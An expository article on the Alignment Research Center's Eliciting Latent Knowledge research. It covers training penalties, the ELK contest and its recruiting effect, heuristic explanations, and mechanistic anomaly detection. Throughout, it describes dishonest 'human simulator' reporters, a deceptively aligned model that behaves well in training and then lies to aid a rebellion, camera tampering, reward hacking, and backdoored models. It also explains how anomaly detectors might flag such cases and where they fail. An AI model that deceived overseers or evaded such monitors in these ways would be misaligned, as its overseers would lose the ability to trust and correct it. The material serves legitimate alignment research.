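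This could keep a reporter honest even after the complete translator has become longer than the human simulator. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits and each new predictor adds 100,000 bits to the dictionary. After 100 steps the translator takes ten million bits, and an ordinary complexity penalty would favour the simulator. But at each step, staying honest takes a 100,000-bit update, while switching to the simulator takes about a million bits, so the honest change is always smaller. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained to be honest early will stay honest because it needs only small updates to do so.

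For this to work, the predictors have to change in small steps. The breaker's counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a second way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, it might first predict the movements of gliders and similar small moving objects, then later also learn to simulate individual cells. It could average the two forecasts, giving the cell-based forecast a weight of 1% at first and more later. The predictor's output then changes smoothly, but the reporter suddenly needs a new dictionary for the cells. If that dictionary takes five million bits and a human simulator takes one million, the penalty favours adding the human simulator.

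The result may be a mixture of both reporters. It would translate honestly whatever the predictor represents as gliders and simulate a person for whatever it represents as cells. If the predictor comes to rely entirely on cells, the honest part will become useless.

A builder could reply that the predictor needs to connect its two ways of forecasting. It might follow gliders in most of the grid and convert them into cells wherever it needs more detail, and the reporter could use that conversion to translate between the two. But ARC's counterexamples already assume that translation is more complicated than either way of forecasting. ARC thought it easy to also assume that the predictor would gain more accuracy by using the bits translation would require to improve its simulation of cells instead, until it no longer needed the gliders.

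### Combining penalties

Christiano and colleagues thought several of these penalties could be useful even if a dishonest reporter still scored best. For example, the reporter that stops early translates honestly whenever it finds no shortcut, so it must have learned how to translate. They thought the hardest part of the problem might be finding any task for which direct translation is useful.

If developers knew which shortcuts such a reporter used, they could search for a dictionary that scored well when combined with them, then answer questions with the dictionary alone. They do not know the shortcuts in advance, since these depend on the predictor and the training data. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding them with imitative generalization, Christiano's earlier proposal for giving people knowledge that gradient descent discovers. People with AI assistants would try to score as high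 as possible, and training would search for the information that helped them most, which should include the dictionary. Later, developers would ask the same people to use that information to answer truthfully instead.

The plan needs penalties strong enough that even dishonest reporters have to rely on honest translation. Christiano and colleagues thought they could plausibly find such penalties, but put the chance below 50%. They expected penalties on computing time and late variables to work best together with checks that a reporter's answers are consistent across scenes. The plan also requires the dictionary to be usable by people, but gradient descent might more easily build the same knowledge into a network that nobody can read. They were most excited about a different approach, which was to examine the reasons why a reporter's answers are consistent, but they could not yet define precisely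 what a reason is.

In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train their varied group of reporters with different combinations of penalties, sometimes combining those on length, computing time and fitting many predictors. They would also include scenes that are easy to describe for anyone who knows what happened but take a lot of computation to lie about convincingly. They had no general method for producing such scenes and would rely on highly skilled people to invent them.

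## Did the contest bring new researchers into alignment?

ARC had two researchers when it published the ELK report and hoped to add one or two more in early 2022, according to the job announcement *ARC is hiring*. The announcement invited applications from anyone excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the report, including people with no research background. The contest let those people try the work first and gave ARC a sample of what they could do.

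The Alignment Research Center told entrants that attempting ELK in the worst case was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". It promised to do its best to answer every clarifying question in the comments, however basic.

In the comments under Holden Karnofsky's post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Xu proposed a test for people with a technical background, such as a degree in mathematics or computer science, who had never engaged with alignment. He would consider them a "pretty good fit" for the field if they produced a decent proposal after about ten hours with the report, ten hours clearing up confusions and ten hours looking for an idea. Someone who had already thought a lot about alignment should need only two to eight hours. He added that a person who fails the test might still make a good researcher.

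*Open Thread 207*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, presented recruitment as a goal of the contest to a much wider readership. It mentioned possible job offers alongside the prizes and called the contest "secretly an attempt to get people in the pipeline".

### Karnofsky's appeal

Karnofsky published his post on 5 January 2022 on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He argued that people should enter the contest even if they would never work at ARC.

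His main reason was that a lack of theoretical progress was holding up everything else. Plenty of money and talent were available to reduce the risk from AI, he wrote, but there were few good ways to use them while nobody knew how hard alignment would be. Research like ARC's might answer that question, but experiments might not, because an AI that deceives people successfully looks the same as an honest one.

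Karnofsky also thought people who form opinions about alignment should see some of the work up close. He compared this to visiting a charity before recommending it to donors, which is useful but not decisive. People who recruit for the field would learn what kind of work they were recruiting for. He had almost no formal technical education, and his basic questions about a draft of the report had already prompted explanations of why some simple fixes fail.

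ARC feared that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky believed that much of what ARC needed was a willingness to keep asking naive questions, probably along with a general technical background. He was not a neutral judge, since he sat on ARC's board and admitted to being "a bit desperate" to improve its chances of hiring well. But he warned readers that almost anyone would find the exercise difficult, confusing and possibly frustrating.

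### Who responded

Several readers reported in the comments how long they had spent and how far they had got.

| Person | Background | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Alignment researcher | About 5 hours on the report, then 1 hour | A rough proposal with its own counterexample |
| Holden Karnofsky | Little technical education, many conversations about AI safety | 20–30 hours | Proposals that would have won $15,000 |
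| Ben West | Manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, some machine learning | About a week | A strategy that beat the report's counterexamples to regularizers but failed to a very similar one |
| Chris Maloof | Software engineer for about 15 years | 8 hours, with about 20 planned | Understood the first part easily and much of the rest with difficulty |
| A machine learning engineer | About 7 years' experience | 2 hours | Two strategies, which the engineer hesitated to submit |

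Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, estimated that someone like her would need about ten hours to read it and ask questions, and another ten to turn an idea into an algorithm with a counterexample. She put the chance of then winning the $5,000 prize at about 50%, which works out to an average of 40 hours of work per prize, or $125 an hour. The expected pay was higher if one counted the chance of a larger award. This was a reasonable offer for a technically trained person with a few free weekends, even one with no interest in joining the field.

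West had never done technical safety research and took a week off from his job to enter. He thought the first three days were well spent but was unsure about the last one or two, because by then he had learned most of what he wanted to know about life as a junior safety researcher. He did not believe his strategy had brought alignment noticeably closer to being solved. But he had expected only about a one-in-three chance of getting as far as he did, and he came away more optimistic about the problem.

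ARC had worried that people would hesitate as the machine learning engineer did. The engineer had thought of the two strategies so easily that he or she assumed they must rest on a misunderstanding, and did not want to waste ARC's time. Cotra and Xu replied that ARC would like to see them. Another reader wrote that he had felt able to contribute to alignment for the first time, but that the vocabulary soon overwhelmed him. He suggested a Zoom class of a couple of hours, and someone pointed him to online discussion groups.

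People in Berkeley had more chances to discuss ELK with others. One contestant later recalled weekend retreats on the problem and conversations about training strategies over lunch and dinner throughout January and February.

About 160 people probably entered. The first round had 30 proposals from 25 people, and the same ratio would give 164 people for all 197 proposals. If each proposal took 20 hours, entrants spent nearly 4,000 hours in total, or about two years of full-time work. Much of that time went into proposals that won nothing, though those entrants could still have learned something. One commented under the Alignment Research Center's first-round results that he had spent a lot of time in what seemed to be blind alleys, but had picked up a few basics of modern machine learning.

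### Newcomers and old hands among the winners

The prizewinners were a more experienced group than the commenters. The Alignment Research Center's final list contains 32 different people, counting Karnofsky and the anonymous "P". At least seven of them were involved in alignment, or in ELK itself, before the contest opened:

- Karnofsky was on ARC's board, and both he and Carl Shulman had commented on the ELK report before publication.
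- Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell had made proposals early enough to receive retroactive prizes.
- Victoria Krakovna, Beth Barnes and Abram Demski were established researchers. By October 2022 Krakovna and Barnes were mentors in MATS, a program that trains people for alignment research, according to *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*.

ARC published the other winners' names without their occupations, so its list does not show how many were new to the field. A prize alone does not prove that the contest brought any of them into alignment research.

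Jacob Hilton is ARC's clearest hiring success. He won two prizes in the first round and later served for a time as ARC's executive director. But he had already done AI research. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* lists a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds and earlier work at OpenAI on interpretability, on how models improve with size, and on training models from human feedback, a standard method for making language models behave as people want. Joining ARC took him from experimental work at a company to theory at a nonprofit.

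Christiano and Xu were ARC's only researchers when the contest opened, so Hilton joined later. ARC may well have noticed him through the contest, but it could also have found him without it. He was a set theorist who had worked at OpenAI, which made him an obvious candidate for a theory group run by OpenAI's former head of language model alignment.

Thane Ruthenis, who won a prize for a proposal to limit which activations the reporter depends on, also kept working on alignment. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports that he won $11,000 in a later contest for work on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. That contest drew 118 entries and gave seven main prizes. His win shows that he stayed interested in alignment and did good work, but not that the ELK contest first got him interested.

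ARC evidently found much of its present team by means other than the contest. Of the five full-time researchers it now lists (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer), only Hilton is named among the prizewinners. Some of the others may have entered without winning, or become interested by reading the report.

Winer, for example, was a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor describes meeting him at a workshop on AI and physics and accepting his invitation to visit ARC. The visitor had been curious about ARC since it began and knew of its reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work.

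### What readers said afterwards

Several people reviewed the ELK report on LessWrong after the contest. The most detailed review came from a contestant who had entered shortly after moving to Berkeley. ELK was one of their first encounters with AI safety. They wrote that most of the benefit came from watching the builder and breaker at work, and that having to explain why a training strategy might produce the human simulator taught them more about alignment than a description of the problem would have.

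The contestant also credited ELK with giving junior researchers a common language and a concrete problem to test themselves on. It led the contestant to spend more time on alignment and to meet future collaborators. The review estimated that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. This is one participant's guess, but the lower figure is consistent with the contest's total of about 160 entrants.

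Some of what entrants learned was wrong. According to the same review, many people did not know whether ELK was the whole alignment problem or what would remain if ARC solved it. Some wondered whether the reporter would have to be superintelligent, and whether ARC would then have to align it too. Christiano later addressed some of these questions in comments, but by then a new group of researchers had based their understanding of alignment on the report. The contestant thought the shared focus might also have reduced independent thinking, which matters in a field where nobody knows which approach will work.

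The contestant was not persuaded by the worst-case standard either. Ranking proposals by how much they reduced the chance of disaster seemed more natural to them than discarding each one after a single counterexample. So a person could learn ARC's method well, and value having learned it, without wanting to do research that way. This was useful information for ARC's hiring, but such a person was more likely to work elsewhere in the field.

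A second reviewer ranked the report among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth and development of the AI safety community. The reviewer praised it for getting many people to look at one problem at once, and thought the experience had shown them how quickly or slowly the field makes progress. A third reviewer gave up after the first few pages because they took so much effort, but had seen few technical works on alignment attract as much engagement and recommended the report as a model of how to present a problem so that more people work on it.

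That last admission shows why these reviews are limited evidence about recruitment. A reader who found the report too hard and lost interest in alignment would have little reason to return to the forum a year later and say so. The third reviewer came back because they already belonged to the community. The reviews are good evidence that the contest got people in or near that community to think hard about one problem, but weaker evidence about how many outsiders it brought in.

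### Would they have come anyway?

The best-documented newcomer is Tamera Lanham, who did not win a prize. In January 2022 the Berkeley contestant invited Lanham, a friend from the University of Pennsylvania, to come and work on ELK. She came, got to know people in AI safety and ended up moving to Berkeley. She describes herself as a machine learning engineer turned AI safety researcher. In August 2022 she proposed externalized reasoning oversight, a research direction that aims to supervise a language model through the reasoning it writes out, and she went on to pursue it as a research resident at Anthropic.

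Her friend's best guess was that the invitation had sped up her career considerably. ELK prompted the invitation, but her career change also depended on several other things. She had already been discussing the risks of advanced AI at a student meetup in Pennsylvania, where she was at first sceptical that anyone could do useful work on systems that did not exist yet. She began developing her research idea while applying to MATS. Without ELK, she might have made the same change a year later through MATS alone, or she might have stayed an engineer.

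MATS could also explain many of the alignment careers that began in 2022. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* describes a six-week trial in which Hubinger was the only mentor. The program aimed to increase the number of people working on alignment theory, the kind of work ARC was recruiting for. By the winter 2022 cohort, it had 17 mentors and offered seminars, workshops and a supervised research project. Someone who entered the ELK contest in February and joined MATS in the autumn could truthfully credit either for bringing them into the field. Other efforts to build the alignment community were also expanding in those months.

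Measuring how many researchers the contest added would require estimating each entrant's chance of taking up alignment work with the contest and without it. Counting the entrants who later took it up is not enough, because some might have done so anyway. As a made-up example, suppose 20 entrants later took up alignment work. If each had a 70% chance of doing so without the contest, it added about six researchers, but if each had a 95% chance, it added about one.

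The winners are a particularly poor group to judge from, because ARC selected them for being good at alignment theory. People with that talent are more likely than others to find work in the field, even without a prize. Comparing them with entrants who narrowly missed a prize would be fairer, but would measure only the effect of the money and recognition. Both groups had read the report, learned the rules and spent many hours on the problem, which is probably how the contest had most of its influence. A better comparison would need similar people who never heard of the contest, and nobody set up such a group in 2022.

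One recipient, Dalrymple, gave Viteri a quarter of his prize because he estimated that a comment of Viteri's had roughly doubled his chance of having his idea. Dalrymple had the idea before the contest, so the help came from an earlier public discussion in which Viteri, another outsider, had posted the comment. The contest enlarged that discussion and paid people to join it, but publishing the report and answering questions would have brought some of the same benefits without a contest.

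The AI Alignment Prize, which rewarded work on any alignment topic from 2017 to 2019, gives a rough idea of what prize money does by itself. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano named six winners from more than 40 entries in the first round and tripled the planned total to $15,000 (*From Announcement*). The next three rounds drew 37, 12 and 10 entries. One reader checked 16 of the awards and found no winner with a full-time project outside alignment, but a winner replied that he had done his entry in his spare time while researching molecule design. The reader had not entered because a competitive entry seemed likely to take a month.

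The ELK contest asked for much less. An entrant needed one new move in a game with published examples, which Xu thought a suitable newcomer could manage in 30 hours. This, along with larger prizes and a bigger community in 2022, probably explains why the contest reached people like West and the software engineers. Most of them spent a few days or weeks working seriously on alignment. The evidence that the contest turned such people into researchers consists of a handful of careers, and Hilton and Lanham, the two best-documented cases, already had other routes into the work.

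## Why did the Center turn to heuristic explanations?

ARC's researchers had found counterexamples to most of the strategies in the ELK report, but they had no clear counterexample to the idea that excited them most, which was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. During 2022, almost all of ARC's research came to focus on this idea.

### Two reasons for giving consistent answers

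Christiano and colleagues sketched the idea in an appendix to the 2021 report. People have many beliefs about how facts go together, such as that a dropped object falls. A reporter that does well in training has to give answers that fit these beliefs. The direct translator's answers fit them because the predictor has to track falling objects to forecast the video, and the translator reports what the predictor tracks. The human simulator's answers do too, because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent with the video.

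A reason here is a way to confirm that the answers will probably be consistent. Suppose people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. Developers could run the whole model on many scenes and see that its answers follow this pattern, but they would learn little about why. They might be able to explain the pattern much more briefly if one neuron represents "diamond in the room at 10 minutes", another represents "diamond in the room at 11 minutes", and a large weight connects them.

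Developers could then search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and penalize the wrong kinds of reason. For example, they could prefer short reasons. The reason for the human simulator's consistency might be longer, because it has to explain patterns in the video before it can explain the answers.

Another option is to treat the reason as evidence that the reporter has matched the predictor's concepts to the right human ones. If the chance of a correct match was, say, one in a million beforehand, the reason would have to be about a million times more likely to appear with a correct reporter than with a random one. A reporter that contains a search for convincing stories would fail this test, because such a search produces consistent answers whether or not they are true.

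Christiano and colleagues thought this might be very hard for a dishonest reporter to cheat. If the reporter found a clever way to appear consistent, its reasoning about what the training process required would explain its consistency, and developers could see that this explanation had nothing to do with the diamond.

### The change of direction

ARC spent much of 2022 trying to define such a reason precisely. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), its first published attempt, appeared in November and described a kind of mathematical argument that supports an estimate without proving it. Later that month, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano explained how such arguments might solve ELK and wrote that ARC had "shifted to focusing almost entirely on this approach". In other posts late that year, ARC discussed whether anyone could find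 explanations of a model's behaviour efficiently, and whether a program could distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

In a 2024 overview of its research, ARC said that some approaches in the ELK report were related to heuristic explanations, but that most were "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing".

The new plan was to define what an explanation is, use explanations to notice when a model does something for a new reason, and find explanations for the behaviour of real models. In late 2022, the first two parts each took up about a third of ARC's research. Christiano expected finding explanations to be the hardest part and thought there was a good chance it was impossible.

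He was still optimistic, partly because any other approach to ELK seemed to face the same known obstacles. Where ARC's ideas for finding explanations failed, gradient descent also seemed unable to learn an honest reporter, even from correct labels. If the search for explanations were the only part that failed, ARC would at least have reduced ELK to a purely algorithmic problem.

The plan was also easier to test on existing models. These models did not yet pose hard cases of ELK, but researchers could easily train one to produce the same output in two different ways. For example, they could train a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. They would know which inputs contained the trigger, so they could check whether a method detected that the model was responding to it.

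### Guessing that things are unrelated

ARC did not expect anyone to prove that the weights of a large network make it predict a stable diamond. A proof has to rule out every possible coincidence. Mathematicians often accept weaker arguments when they estimate something they cannot prove, and ARC wanted to turn that practice into exact rules.

Their standard example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to *N* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *N*. Nobody can easily calculate how often *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime, but one can start by treating the two events as unrelated and multiplying:

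1/ln *N* × 1/ln *N* = 1/ln² *N*.

Near 10,000, the chance that *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime is roughly one in 100, so we would expect about one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. Someone may then point out that if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. With all the known corrections, the estimate for large numbers is about 30% higher than the original one.

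The same calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one. We have to drop that estimate once we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu call the starting guess the presumption of independence. Without any information about how *X* and *Y* are related, one estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in essentially this form. They randomly sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned readers not to take the figure too seriously because they had no formal rule for what counted as convincing.

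### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator is a program that would apply such rules automatically. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the expression's value. The Center's *Research update* compares it to a proof verifier, which checks a proof but does not look for one. A heuristic estimator likewise uses only the arguments it receives. Unlike a verifier, it gives an estimate even when it has no arguments, and a later argument can overturn that estimate.

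Take three fair bits, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. What is the chance that "*x*₁ and *x*₂" and "*x*₁ and *x*₃" are both true? Each statement is true a quarter of the time. With no further arguments, the estimator treats them as unrelated and answers

1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

Now someone gives it the argument that both statements contain *x*₁. If *x*₁ is 0, which happens half the time, both are false. If *x*₁ is 1, the first depends only on *x*₂ and the second only on *x*₃. Nobody has pointed out a connection between those two bits, so the estimator presumes that they are independent and multiplies again:

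1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/8.

This is the right answer, since all three bits have to be 1. The argument replaced one presumption of independence with a more accurate one.

Corrections can be much larger than this. For example, two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to a third cube, but treating the relevant events as unrelated gives near certainty that some do. The estimate fails because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. An estimator that had not received this argument would give a probability of 1 to something false, because its probabilities allow for chance but not for a connection that nobody has pointed out.

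One could also estimate such quantities by sampling random cases, but ARC wanted another method for two reasons. First, sampling is infeasible for very rare events. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. Second, and more importantly for ELK, sampling shows how often something happens but not why. ARC hoped that an estimate derived from the structure of a computation would contain something like the reason.

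### What a good estimator should do

In the 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues list six properties they would want:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate.
- If someone can prove that a quantity is not negative, there is an argument that keeps its estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
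- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating the arguments or changing their order changes nothing.
- If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

The Center's researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties, though they did not show that one was impossible. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, lacked only the third. It goes through a computation step by step, tracking averages, covariances (which measure how far two quantities vary together), and similar measures for larger groups of quantities. The arguments determine which of these it tracks, and it assumes the rest are zero.

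That assumption can lead to impossible results. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is 0.9, and so is that of *Y* and *Z*, but nobody has told the estimator to track the covariance of *X* and *Z*. It therefore uses 0 and estimates the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² as

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

The average of a square cannot be negative. If *X* and *Z* both correlate strongly with *Y*, they should also correlate with each other, so a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the estimate 0.42. But when the missing information concerns larger groups of quantities, the authors knew of no such repair that ran in less than exponential time. They could also replace every negative estimate of a square with 0, but this would discard information already in the estimate and break the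 rule about sums.

The authors deliberately did not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator guesses that they add up to 0. The numbers are actually +1, −1 and −1, so their sum is −1. A proof that the first number is +1 moves the estimate from 0 to 1, which is further from the truth. The authors expected that someone who chose arguments to mislead could usually make an estimate worse. ARC would therefore need a way to find arguments without favouring a particular answer.

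The paper left the central problem unsolved, but ARC considered cumulant propagation a good enough example of an explanation to start working out how to use explanations.

### The usual reason for seeing a diamond

Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's proposal for using explanations. Filan (2023) introduced an interview with Xu on the subject by asking whether one could detect an AI's bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it would look like. In the SmartVault, it would work as follows:

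1. Developers collect scenes in which the camera shows the diamond and they are confident that it really is there.
2. They find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights and the kind of scenes it receives, of why it so often predicts a picture of a diamond.
3. The AI proposes a new plan, and the predictor again forecasts a picture of a diamond.
4. A program checks whether the same explanation accounts for this forecast. If it does not, the owner rejects the plan.

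The second step is to explain the picture of a diamond, which is a particular pattern of millions of pixels. The views from different cameras are consistent with one another, and the picture hardly changes from one minute to the next. If the predictor models physics in detail, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the camera is now filming different atoms. The picture stays the same only because the robber chose a fake that reflects light in the same way. If the robber instead covers the lens with a photograph, the light reaching the camera comes from the photograph rather than from a diamond or a fake.

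Even if a robber left a replica that was perfect down to the last atom, the diamond would not appear on camera for the normal reason. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them. The robber would have caused an enormous disturbance and arranged for it to leave everything looking the same. Christiano suggested that it might be impossible to steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If a robber did manage it, one could reasonably say that nothing had been stolen.

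ARC wanted to detect when a model produced an output in a new way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. These can differ because a model can process an ordinary scene in a new way or a strange scene in its usual way.

### What it would solve, and what it assumes

The owner would not need a direct translator, or any reporter trained on human answers. People would not have to understand the explanation, since a program would compare it with the new case. But the owner would learn much less than from an honest reporter. They would find out that the diamond was on screen for an unusual reason, but not where it had gone.

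The same method might catch a deceptively aligned AI. In Christiano's example, a model is trying to make as many paperclips as possible. It predicts videos accurately during training because it must do so to survive, but after deployment it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Its predictions vary during training because its beliefs about the videos vary, but during the rebellion they vary because of its strategy. If the detector flagged this difference, people could shut the model down and retrain it on that case, although this would be too late if the first false prediction, or the shutdown itself, caused a catastrophe.

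All this assumes that explanations exist, that developers can find them, and that a program can check whether one covers a new case. It also assumes a set of trusted scenes with almost no tampering. To allow for some tampering, developers choose a number ε larger than its probable share of the scenes and consider every set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases in which the diamond appears. Because any of these sets might be the complete list of good reasons, developers treat a new case as suspicious if even one set fails to account for it.

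The following invented figures show how this works with ε set at 0.1%.

| Why the camera shows a diamond | Share of trusted cases | Share the other reasons cover | Verdict on a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 80% | 20% | Accepted |
| The lock holds | 19.94% | 80.06% | Accepted |
| A dog scares the robber away | 0.05% | 99.95% | Flagged |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 99.99% | Flagged |

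Without the lock, the remaining reasons cover far less than 99.9% of cases, so the lock must be among the good reasons. Both the dog and the tampering are rare enough to leave out. The method catches the tampering but also raises a false alarm about the dog. Developers could lower ε to 0.02% if they trusted their scenes that much.

### When the AI should do something new

A smaller ε does not help when a good plan has no precedent in the trusted scenes. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of those scenes. If the AI then stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason the explanation does not cover. The detector may flag this defence just as it would flag tampering.

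Christiano also posted *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) to the AI Alignment Forum, where a commenter argued that this was the typical important case, since people want powerful AI largely because it can do things in ways they have not seen before.

Christiano had called it a more severe problem than the rare false alarms. He thought the method would still allow some superhuman plans, as long as the diamond appeared on camera by the usual mechanism. For deceptive alignment, it might be enough to flag unfamiliar situations for people to examine more closely. He also proposed using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, to distinguish a clever defence from tampering.

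In the trusted scenes, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being there. When a clever defence keeps the diamond in place, they still agree for that reason. Tampering has to affect both sensors without acting through the diamond. The detector would therefore look for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading separately but accounts for as little as possible of the agreement between them.

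If a clever defence protects the diamond, an explanation of the camera's picture has to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. To account for the trusted scenes, the explanation must already include the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors, so it covers the agreement here too. If the plan tampers with the sensors, the explanation can include the tampering's effects on the camera and the plate but leave out why they match. The agreement is then unexplained, and the detector flags the plan. Whether this works depends on what explanations turn out to be, and ARC mostly set the idea aside until it knew what they were.

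### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, was sceptical of the organization's plans when he left and wrote three posts about the obstacles. Hilton (2025) recommended the posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

Matolcsi doubted that anyone could draw the line between tampering and harmless novelty. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond drops back into place. It is unclear whether the diamond is then on camera for the usual reason. His colleagues agreed that a detector might raise a false alarm in a case this strange, but Matolcsi feared that it would also do so whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar type of drill. He added that it was hard even to debate this properly,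 because ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

ARC often studied an easier version of the problem, in which developers have a slow model they trust and train a fast one to give the same answers. An anomaly is a case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The detector has to flag these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi did not think the slow model would help much. For example, the slow model might be a chess program that works through every possible continuation, while the fast model is a neural network that plays well without doing so. The two often choose the same move, but he could not imagine how to match the network's activations to the steps of the exhaustive search.

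By then ARC had built on its two-sensor idea to find another way of telling tampering from harmless novelty. If an AI carries out only half of an honest plan, the robber may get away, but all the cameras will show an empty pedestal. If it carries out only half of a plan to tamper with two cameras, one may show the diamond and the other the empty pedestal. Developers could have the predictor forecast what the cameras would show after partial versions of a plan, and reject the plan if any of those versions would leave the cameras showing different things.

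Matolcsi thought this was clever and supported experiments of this kind, but he had several doubts:

- A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion partial versions. He expected that an efficient search could deal with this.
- The AI might hire people to do the tampering. If it carried out only part of that plan, they would probably either do the whole job or not turn up, and the cameras would agree in both cases.
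- The robber might be the one tampering. An honest AI would then have to defend both cameras, and if it carried out half its plan it might defend only one. The cameras would disagree, and the developers would reject an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.
- He did not see what heuristic explanations added. Developers could delete parts of a plan without them. Deleting parts of an explanation might catch the hired tamperers, but he had no idea what a predictor should forecast after someone deleted "gravity is constant".

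He also questioned whether the approach could catch deceptive AIs. An AI that seeks power behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later, and it may turn on people for the same reason. A detector that classified reasons this broadly would not flag the betrayal as unusual. Classifying them more narrowly might catch it, but would also raise more false alarms. Such an AI might also have done small, unnoticed harm during training, in which case the trusted examples would already include harmful behavior.

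An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi agreed that false alarms were among the most serious problems, and said that Christiano still believed ARC could solve all of them. ARC's aim was a formal account of heuristic arguments that was good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher defended the work on the grounds that such an account would probably be useful for something, even if anomaly detection had to change. This is a reasonable defence of studying explanations, but it does not answer most of Matolcsi's objections to anomaly detection.

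### On hold

By June 2026 anomaly detection had become an optional part of ARC's plans. In the Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer lists five ingredients for aligning a powerful AI and marks only anomaly detection as optional. The main plan is now to estimate from a model's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

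Winer, writing for himself and not for ARC, reports that nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, though he thinks it sounds sensible in English. He could not begin to explain how it would work and did not get the sense that anyone else at ARC could. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is "mostly on the back burner" while they study why models perform well.

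In its 2024 overview, ARC presented estimates of rare failures as a way to keep an AI aligned in unfamiliar situations, and anomaly detection as its most promising way to use explanations for ELK. Winer still thinks a working version would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which an AI finds ways to score well without doing what people wanted. He also says it might tell whether the world looks good because it is good or because somebody hacked the cameras. This was the SmartVault problem, and ARC has set aside its most direct approach to it.

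Others have continued to work on anomaly detection. *MAD Agenda*, by a researcher outside ARC, proposes several mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress, but still describes defining the problems as work to be done. Experimenters have built detectors without a settled definition. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that some detectors worked well on particular tasks but none worked across all models and tasks.

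## How far has the work on heuristic explanations got?

At the start of 2024, ARC had a plan for using explanations of neural networks, but it had no definition of an explanation and no way to find explanations. Its papers that year dealt with smaller problems that it could state precisely.

### Rare failures, backdoors and predictable errors

Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on ordinary inputs could run for years without revealing the deception. *Low probability estimation* describes his team's search for better ways to estimate the chance of a rare output, using small language models with one to four layers.

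"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two kinds of method. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more common, then corrects for the search. If the search makes an output 1,000 times as common, each occurrence counts for only a thousandth as much. Quadratic logit decomposition uses the internal numbers that produce the model's output on ordinary inputs, and extrapolates to combinations of them that have not come up. Importance sampling did better, though both methods beat running random inputs and counting how often the output appears.

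This was a poor result for ARC's approach, which depends on looking inside the model. But a search only helps if it can find the inputs that cause bad behaviour. A model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a particular huge number, and nobody knows how to compute those factors. ARC wants to train out that behaviour too, so it still needs a method that works without finding an example.

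The Alignment Research Center also published *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which describes a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker changes a program so that it behaves differently on one secret, randomly chosen input. The defender has to recognize that input when it arrives. The defender can win efficiently if the program belongs to a class that is easy to learn from examples. For general programs, the attacker can win by scrambling the code if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

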